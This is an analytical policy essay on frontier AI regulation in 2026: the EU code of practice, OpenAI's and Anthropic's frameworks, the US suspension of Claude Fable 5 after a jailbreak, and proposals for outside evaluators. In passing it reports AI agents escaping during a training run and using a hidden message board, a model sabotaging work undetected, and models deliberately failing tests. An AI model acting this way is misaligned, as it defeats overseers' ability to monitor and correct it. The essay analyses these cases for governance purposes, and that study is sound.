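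OpenAI now wants other developers to accept a similar burden of proof. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a proposal by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, under which companies would have to show they have adequate safeguards before their models pass each agreed level of capability. The test for the first level would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. That seems a sensible place to start after Astra, although the proposal does not settle who would enforce the requirement.

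The levels would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make a model much more dangerous without reaching the next level. OpenAI has published its own models' figures to encourage a common measure, but it calculated them with internal code, and outsiders can't verify them.

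## The European code of practice: a written justification of acceptable risk

Anthropic and OpenAI judged their own models against policies they had written themselves. European Union law now requires companies like these to assess and reduce the risks of their most advanced models, and a public authority can check whether they do. Most of the large developers have also signed a code of practice that requires them to explain to that authority in writing why the remaining risk is acceptable.

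### The AI Act and the voluntary code

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A systemic risk comes specifically from the abilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely as other businesses build on a model. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

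According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these providers must test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyber and physical attack.

Independent experts drafted the code to explain how a company can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but companies can show compliance by following the code, with less paperwork than other methods require (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta declined to sign (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). The law still applies to companies that don't sign.

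The code appeared on 10 July 2025 and the duties took effect on 2 August, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for another year. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### From a list of risks to a decision

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a process that a company must complete before it releases a model. The company must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful people. It must also look for others, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights.

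For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".

The company then defines risk tiers, mostly in terms of what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level. The company must explain how using the tiers keeps each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin, because the model may improve after the tests, the testers may have missed some of its abilities, or someone may get around the safeguards.

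Suppose a company decides that a model enters a dangerous tier for biology when it solves 60% of a set of laboratory problems. Its new model solves 48%. After the company released its previous model, better tools raised that model's score by 10 points, so the company subtracts a margin of 10 points and sets its limit at 50%. The new model is below that limit. If the company added five more points to the margin in case its testers had missed something, the limit would be 45%, and it would have to treat the model as dangerous.

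The code requires only that the margin be "appropriate", so in a close case the company's choice of margin can determine the result. But the company has to write down its margin and its reasons, so a reviewer can dispute them.

A company may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, improve the safeguards and repeat the assessment. Because the rule covers development, it applies in principle to the kind of training run in which OpenAI's agents escaped.

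### What the Model Report must contain

The company explains its decision in a Safety and Security Model Report, which it sends to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The main contents are:

| Part of the report | What the company must provide | What a reviewer can ask |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Detailed reasons why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins | Does the conclusion follow from the evidence? |
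| Expiry conditions | Foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold | Has any of them happened? |
| Decision | How the company decided to proceed, and whether outsiders influenced it | Did anyone independent have a say? |
| Tests | Methods, results, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test | Did the model fail for the reason the company gives? |
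| Safeguards | What they are, why they are robust enough, and their limitations | Would they stop a real attacker? |
| Changes ahead | Plans for the next six months, and developments that affect safeguards, such as reasoning that people find harder to read | Will the safeguards still work? |

The justification and the expiry conditions make this much closer to a safety case than a list of test scores would be. The five samples are a modest check. If a model deliberately failed in 10% of its runs, five random samples would include such a run only 41% of the time. A reviewer would need 29 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one, though the AI Office can ask for more than five.

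The company must update the report if one of its expiry conditions occurs, or if anything else seriously undermines the justification. The code's examples are similar to the conditions that a cyber inability case needs: further training, new tools, a larger computing budget, better testing methods, and a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one. The company must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

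If the company deliberately changes a model, it has to finish the new assessment before releasing the change. If something else undermines the justification, it only has to update the report within a "reasonable amount of time". The company can keep selling the model in the meantime. It has to restrict the model only if it concludes that the risk is no longer acceptable, or soon won't be.

### Attackers and outside testers

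The code requires companies to test their safeguards "under adversarial pressure", for example with jailbreaks and fine-tuning meant to remove a model's refusals. The more a company's decision depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the company has to test that safeguard. A company that relies on classifiers to stop weapons misuse therefore has to test those classifiers more thoroughly than a company whose model can't help with weapons.

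The code requires testers eliciting a model's capabilities to be at least as skilled as the people who might misuse it, and to minimise the risk that the model fails on purpose. These are the right requirements, but the code doesn't explain how a company would show that it has met them. The same comparison between testers and attackers was the weakest step in estimating the harm that safeguards prevent.

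Under the code, each company sets a Security Goal naming the attackers who must not be able to steal its model. These must include outside criminals with the resources of about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, who already have major hacking infrastructure and spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They must also include insiders, among whom the code counts AI models that try to copy themselves out. The code doesn't name hostile states, so a company has to include them only if it expects them to attack.

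As with smart cards, stating the attacker's resources lets a reviewer judge whether the defence is strong enough. But the definition dates from 2025 and doesn't say what AI tools the ten professionals have. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run in AISI's hardest network test cost $168, so €1 million would pay for more than 5,000 runs. AISI's test was easier than a real break-in in several ways, but that much automated help would still make the ten professionals a stronger attacker.

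Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. One exception covers a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both relied on comparisons with earlier models, but the code allows this exemption only if the new model scores essentially no higher on relevant benchmarks and the company knows of no other reason to think the risk has increased. The code is a little generous in accepting a model released before it as the reference, even if nobody has assessed that model under the code.

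The other exception applies when a company searches early and can't find a qualified evaluator. It may then proceed, but must allow for the extra uncertainty in its decision. A company with a tight launch date might want to use this exception, and whether it can depends largely on who counts as qualified and independent. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes an AI Office workshop on that question.

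After release, companies must also give outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exemption applies. A company normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. This may be one of the code's most useful rules, because the evaluators can publish results that the company would rather withhold.

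### How OpenAI interprets the code

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, is the public summary of the policy that the code requires. It also serves as OpenAI's framework under a California law. OpenAI (2026) says its older Preparedness Framework is still the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

The new document covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, including a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

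OpenAI defines three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. For weapons, a model reaches Tier 2 if it gives novices meaningfully more help in making known biological or chemical threats than the tools available in 2021 did. Like Anthropic's 2023 baseline for Opus 4, this baseline doesn't rise as rival models improve.

OpenAI also treats capability test results as a lower bound on what users might later get from the model. It has sometimes assumed that a model had crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. Both practices rightly put the burden of proof on the claim that a model is below the threshold.

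The final decision is much less exact. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a tier by "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". For example, one sign of Tier 2 for loss of control is that a model can "reliably" evade detection. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed when told to, and OpenAI itself decides whether that is often enough to count as reliable. It then deploys the model if the remaining risk is within "acceptable levels", which it doesn't define.

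In several places, the document also seems to ask for less than the code does:

| Subject | The code | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | The company must define measurable tiers | The approach is "exploratory", with no tiers listed |
| Outside evaluators | Required, with two exceptions | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |
| Six-month update | Required unless the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools are unchanged, or another exception applies | OpenAI decides whether to update, and needn't if abilities haven't "materially" changed |

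The full policy that OpenAI sends to the AI Office may be stricter than this summary. But the public can read only the summary, and couldn't use it to show that OpenAI had broken the code.

The cyber tiers may already be out of date. The highest, Tier 3, closely matches the Critical threshold that GPT-6 Astra reached in September. Because the code requires at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, OpenAI seems to need a fourth tier for Astra. It may have added one since May.

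### Who decides what is acceptable?

California's rules for driverless cars come closer to a traditional safety-case regime:

| Question | The European code | California's robotaxi rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides how much risk is acceptable? | The company, which must justify its criteria | The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which must find no "unreasonable risk" |
| Who must be satisfied before release? | The company | The DMV |
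| When does the authority get the full case? | By release, or up to 15 business days later | Before it grants a deployment permit |

Under the code, a company can use the extra 15 business days only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. It must also send an interim report that contains the justification but need not include the detailed test evidence behind it. People could therefore be using a model for three weeks before the AI Office sees that evidence.

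The DMV doesn't define "unreasonable" any better than OpenAI defines "acceptable", but the DMV makes its judgement without profiting from the release. British law sets its own test by requiring risks to be as low as reasonably practicable. The European code requires appropriate safeguards, but leaves the company to propose the limit those safeguards must meet.

There is a case for this arrangement. Nobody yet knows how to quantify most of these risks defensibly, and a regulator that had to approve every model would need expertise that is mostly inside the companies. Because companies must commit to criteria in writing, the AI Office can compare those criteria and challenge the weakest.

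In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it enforces. Companies decide what "safe" means, which test is conclusive and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would reveal these choices without dictating them. Her criticism is a bit too strong for companies that have signed the code, since they must justify their criteria and keep a record of key decisions for the AI Office, but it is fairer about what people outside the AI Office can see.

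Companies publish only summaries of the policy and the Model Report, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove details that would weaken safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. Some secrecy is unavoidable, as with the nuclear design basis threat, but outsiders must therefore rely on the AI Office to notice a bad argument.

### What the Commission has done so far

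The AI Office was already interpreting the code before it could enforce it. In July 2026 it met the Signatory Taskforce, a group of companies that have signed the code. According to Digital-Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the office told the companies they could rely on "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict proof. Companies use these clauses to justify weaker safeguards on the grounds that rival models already pose the same danger. If the AI Office holds to this position, one careless release will be less likely to lower the standard for other companies.

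The AI Office can now demand documents, test models itself and request corrective measures. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

In one set of requests, the Commission asked about security, independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. It didn't name the recipients, but a senior commissioner reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The Commission sent another set to more than 30 companies that hadn't published the required summaries of their training data.

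These requests are an early step and don't imply that a company has broken the law. But they give the AI Office a way to test what companies tell it, because a company can face fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, according to Mondaq. If the answers aren't good enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. Mätzler reports that the office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. A whistleblower might have told a regulator about the message board that OpenAI's agents were using in June.

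The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, gives guidance on who inside a company should be responsible for risk. It covers four roles: managing the risk, supporting and monitoring that work, overseeing it, and providing assurance that it is adequate. A company can satisfy this part of the code by, among other things, giving the monitoring role to an executive who isn't also in charge of research or products.

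OpenAI gives the oversight role for Europe to the board of its Irish subsidiary. Its framework doesn't specify whether those directors could stop a release that managers in the United States had approved.

Much now depends on whether the AI Office has enough skilled staff to challenge what companies send it. When the code appeared, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and much higher pay for technical specialists. Their statement, which accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, said they had written the chapter for only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years. Unless the Commission raises or replaces that threshold, the same staff could have to divide their attention among many models that are far from the most dangerous.

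## Claude Fable 5 and the American dispute over who decides

On 12 June 2026, the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, its newest public model, three days after release. American officials had no equivalent of the published code that Europe's AI Office can cite when it challenges a developer, so they used export controls. Anthropic said the officials' letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

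### Ten days from executive order to suspension

President Trump planned to sign an order on frontier AI on 21 May but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects" of it. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, mentions reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders had called him beforehand.

Trump signed a narrower version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Under one clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence.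 Agencies had until 1 August to set up the tests, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

Anthropic didn't wait for the tests to exist, and neither did the government:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the order |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners |
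| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars all foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic suspends both for everyone |
| 18 June | Members of the House of Representatives from both parties ask for the legal basis |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

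Most of these dates come from Anthropic, but an American official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The House letter is less well documented, and the account of it here comes from Tech Jacks Solutions (2026).

Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it had to shut out Americans too. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the ban the first known use of American export controls of this kind.

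Export controls are an odd way to deal with a jailbreak, because a trick that gets past a model's safeguards works just as well for an American criminal. They make more sense if officials mainly feared that a foreign government would use the model. They also had the advantage of taking effect at once, while a new law letting the government stop an unsafe model would have taken months at least.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

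Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. If Fable 5's safeguards failed completely, the public would have something close to Mythos 5, so the case for releasing Fable 5 depended on a safeguards argument.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, and that the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws.

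Anthropic later repeated the exercise with other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models found the same flaws, and that all eight it tested could write the same demonstration. This was the company's own test, but others could easily repeat it. The result is good evidence that this particular jailbreak gave attackers very little they didn't already have.

Officials may have been more worried about what else the safeguards would let through. Testers had spent thousands of hours attacking them before release without finding a universal jailbreak, yet someone found a way past them within days. But narrow jailbreaks are so common that finding one is only weak evidence of a serious hole. Suppose officials thought there was a 10% chance of a serious hole, and that someone would find a narrow jailbreak in the first few days 90% of the time if there was one and 60%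 of the time if there wasn't. The discovery would then raise the chance of a serious hole to only about 14%.

Anthropic argued that recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government treated every developer the same way. That seems right, since no developer claims that its model is impossible to jailbreak. Suspending the model for a few days to check for something worse would still have been defensible, given what it could do without its safeguards. The letter sent to the company is harder to defend, because it didn't tell the company what to check.

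### The terms of Fable 5's return

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. Someone who keeps trying may still succeed occasionally, but Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests from ordinary users.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own experts thought well of the old safeguards, which had supposedly justified the suspension.

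Anthropic also made four commitments to the government. It would:

- give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards
- tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks
- provide staff and computing power for joint research
- work on a shared, voluntary standard for the industry

Anthropic was already doing some of this work, and it didn't say which promises, if any, the government had demanded. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the result as a fragile truce.

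The most useful product of the dispute may be a proposed scale for judging jailbreaks, which Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four criteria:

| Criterion | Question | The Amazon jailbreak, on Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How much more can the attacker do than with existing tools? | Almost nothing |
| Breadth | For how many kinds of attack does it work? | Few |
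| Ease of use | How much skill and effort does an attack take? | Probably little, since the request was simple |
| Discoverability | How easily can someone find the technique? | Easier once people had read about it |

The smart card industry scores attacks in a similar way, but also publishes the points and the total that each certificate requires. Anthropic's June outline included neither, so a developer and a government could agree on all four answers and still disagree about whether to withdraw the model.

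### Dean Ball's objection: a licence without requirements

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, had argued from the start that the voluntary scheme would turn into a licence. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written later in June, he thought events had proved him right. The government had withdrawn Fable 5, and it now appeared to have asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies. (Ball notes that he isn't giving OpenAI's view.)

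Ball's main complaint was that nobody, including the officials who would grant permission, knew what a company had to do to get it. An official with no standard to apply will find it safest to say no. Ball also doubted that the government could write a good standard soon. It had dismissed a new head of CAISI within days of hiring him, and had reportedly ordered the rest of the staff to stop work for much of the crisis.

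Delay is expensive because developers earn back much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. Ball adds that developers improve safeguards by watching how large numbers of people use a model, which they can't do while it is withheld. He also fears that only the government and a few powerful companies will have the best AI. But he thinks the administration was right that the danger required some action, and he blames people who had spent the previous year playing down the risks.

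His prediction that the government would keep refusing was too pessimistic. Fable 5 came back within weeks, and OpenAI released the more capable GPT-6 Astra in September. The public can't tell whether officials had settled on a standard by then or had stopped insisting on one, so his complaint about unpublished requirements is still valid.

The executive order creates no licence, but it doesn't stop officials from using other powers, as the Commerce Department did ten days later. After that, a sensible company would ask officials before releasing a powerful model, even though no law required it to.

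### What the government could reasonably keep secret

There is a good case for keeping some of the criteria secret. If the NSA published its test tasks, developers could train their models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would mean much less. Some tasks might also use unpatched software flaws. A foreign government could learn from an exact threshold which abilities worry American officials most.

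Nuclear regulators keep the design basis threat secret for similar reasons. But the operators who must defend against it know what it is, so they can prepare and find out whether they have passed. Anthropic says it had to suspend its models without receiving specific details or written evidence from the government.

The government could publish most of what Ball wants without exposing the tests, including which official decides, what kinds of evidence count, how long a review takes and how a company can appeal. Ball also wants a civilian agency such as CAISI to do the testing, mostly without classification. That may be difficult for the most sensitive cyber tests. But CAISI also tests for chemical and biological risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), and the order's classified process doesn't cover those.

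### State laws and the White House accord

American states have mostly relied on public disclosure by developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Neither law gives the state power to approve a model before release.

Two later California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, had passed the legislature by 9 September, when OpenAI endorsed them in Lehane (2026), *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. SB 813 would create a way to designate qualified, independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set rules for AI auditors.

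Three weeks later, Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The companies promised to monitor what their models can do and whether the models follow human intentions, and to have an outside auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

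| Arrangement | What someone must show | To whom | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June 2026 | The developer may submit its model for cyber tests | The NSA and other agencies | None under the order for a developer that declines |
| SB 53, California | The developer's safety framework, a report on each new frontier model, and serious incidents | The public, with incidents going to a state office | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
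| RAISE Act, New York | A similar framework, and serious incidents within 72 hours | The public and the state | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| SB 813, California | An assessor's qualifications and independence | A state process | The assessor can be designated |
| AB 1405, California | An auditor's independence and openness about its work | A state register | The auditor becomes accountable under the rules |
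| White House accord | The developer's safety practices | An outside auditor or evaluator | No legal penalty |

In June, OpenAI proposed basing national rules on Illinois's SB 315 and the first two state laws. The rules would cover risk assessment, independent audits, incident reports, and protection of model weights and whistleblowers. In exchange, Congress would override state laws on the same risks.

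Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thinks OpenAI's proposal could be a deal worth considering, but only if someone enforces it. He says million-dollar fines are far too small for companies this large. He also worries that Congress would weaken the state rules further and never return to the subject. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* is firmer than OpenAI's proposal. Anthropic says transparency is no longer sufficient, and that Congress shouldn't override state laws unless it passes something at least as strong as the company's own framework.

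### Should the testers also decide?

None of these arrangements requires a developer to convince anyone outside the company before release. OpenAI's June plan would have made CAISI's tests mandatory for the most capable models, but CAISI could only have recommended changes, not blocked a release. Mowshowitz quotes a journalist who pointed out that the plan was unclear about what would happen if the tests suggested a model was too dangerous.

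Anthropic wanted the government to have more power. On 10 June, two days before the suspension, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)). After the government blocked its model, Anthropic still said the government should have the power to block models, but under a law with a transparent and fair process "grounded in technical facts".

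This position is consistent, and the Fable 5 case supports it. CAISI could test the safeguards, but officials who weren't bound by any published test made the decision. OpenAI's plan has the opposite weakness, because a company could release a model despite a very bad result from CAISI and face legal risk only for what happened afterwards.

Of the three proposed judges, only a government neither profits from the release nor depends on the developer for income. But it may lack expert staff, as Ball says CAISI did, and its decisions can change with politics. An outside auditor may have better experts. The smart card industry relies on laboratories that developers normally pay, but a national certifier checks the laboratories' work. Most AI auditors have no certifier checking theirs, so their independence from the developer matters much more.

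### How independent are the outside evaluators?

In September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first "embedded evaluator". Embedded evaluators have access much like an employee's, rather than testing a finished model for a few days. They can watch training, talk to staff and look at how the company builds and deploys its models. Amodei argued that they could check whether a company follows the practices it claims to, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Reviewers like these might well have caught the false claims about the Nimrod, which nobody had checked against the aircraft.

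Accenture was a questionable choice. Anthropic pays it directly for the work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group that sells Anthropic's AI to other companies. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. That seems a minimum requirement, because an auditor that could lose a sales partnership as well as its fee over a harsh report has much more reason to be gentle.

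Anthropic has since brought in evaluators with fewer commercial ties. Six researchers from METR have had similar access since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, partly to meet its promises under the White House accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their work:

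| Organisation | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether selected models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether the safeguards would notice |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in two separate assessments |
| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss after training |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

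Depending on the task, assessors can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of a model, far more than most outside testers get. But all four tasks concern the models' own behaviour, and none is mainly about whether people can get around the safeguards, which was the issue with Fable 5. Goodfire is also closer to a helpful colleague than an auditor, although it will publish its findings.

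An evaluator that refuses payment can still have ties to the companies it evaluates. METR takes no money from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing power gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at AI companies. Robin Bloomfield, one of the inventors of Assurance 2.0, told NPR that some overlap is hard to avoid, because people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths.

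Access can be too short to be useful. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed to evaluate Astra in five business days and got four. A voluntary standard adopted by several evaluators says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio had to reduce the scope of its work, so a reader who knew only that outsiders had tested Astra would get too favourable an impression.

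Publication is also in dispute. When METR tested Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text. Some review is reasonable, since a report might reveal a dangerous technique. Such review would be easier to trust if the company could remove only specified kinds of secrets and the evaluator could say where it had removed them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says the companies have "all the bargaining power" and that only a law requiring outside evaluations would change this. He is probably right about time and access. If an evaluator refuses a four-day test, the company can release the model anyway. A law that made the company wait for the evaluator would shift bargaining power to the evaluator.

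### An industry standard for monitoring

OpenAI has also proposed that companies write common standards without waiting for the government. In September, Lehane, its head of global affairs, said the company wanted to start with monitoring for models that pursue a goal in ways people didn't intend. He presented this as an addition to mandatory federal rules. Since the companies know most about monitoring, they could probably write a useful first version faster than Congress.

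AI companies would have an interest in writing an industry standard that they already meet. The standard would work better if outside evaluators could report a company that broke it, and if companies couldn't change it whenever a release was at stake. Amodei has also pointed out that competitors may need government support before they can legally agree to some kinds of coordination, such as limits on how fast they improve their models.

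### The proposals of 30 November

Amodei and OpenAI published new plans within hours of each other. Both plans would require a developer to show that its safeguards had kept up before it built a more capable system, so the developer would have to make its argument long before release.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for a law. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) lists five rules:

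- Companies would assess the risks of training and using models internally, as well as of releasing them.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out compulsory tests.
- Embedded evaluators would have access like an employee's.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to improve later ones.
- The government could block training or deployment when a model's abilities passed certain limits without matching progress in safeguards.

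Companies that followed the rules would still be liable for harm, so a developer could not treat a passed test as a complete defence. States could also set stricter rules.

Anthropic is trying its own waiting period, of only 14 days. If each model takes 180 days to build and the developer needs the previous model to start the next, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by about 8%, while a wait of 60 to 90 days lengthens it by a third to a half. Fourteen days is about ten business days, half the time a proper test often needs under the evaluators' standard. Anthropic also took a more substantial step by delaying the first stage of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment.

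OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* goes further in one respect. Altman and Brockman want to limit how far even perfectly aligned AI can surpass people, because people may be unable to control what they can't understand. The limit could rise as safeguards and human abilities improve. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and want other developers to promise the same.

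On the question of who decides, OpenAI's proposal is much weaker:

| Question | Amodei | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What must a developer show? | Safeguards have kept pace with the model's abilities | Safeguards are sufficient for the next level, starting with monitoring |
| Who checks? | Government agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Left open |
| What happens if the developer fails? | The government can block training or deployment | The developer shouldn't proceed, but enforcement is left open |

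OpenAI accepts that applying its standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment", as quoted in Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'*. Any standard for these risks requires judgement, so it matters a great deal whose judgement counts. If each company decides for itself that its monitoring is good enough, the new rule will add little to the policies that OpenAI and Anthropic already have.

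Some critics think both plans are too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei replies that a complete halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build such systems first. Trump, by contrast, has used the risk of China catching up to argue for lighter rules. The incoming Democratic majority in Congress may make a law more likely, but Trump could still veto it.
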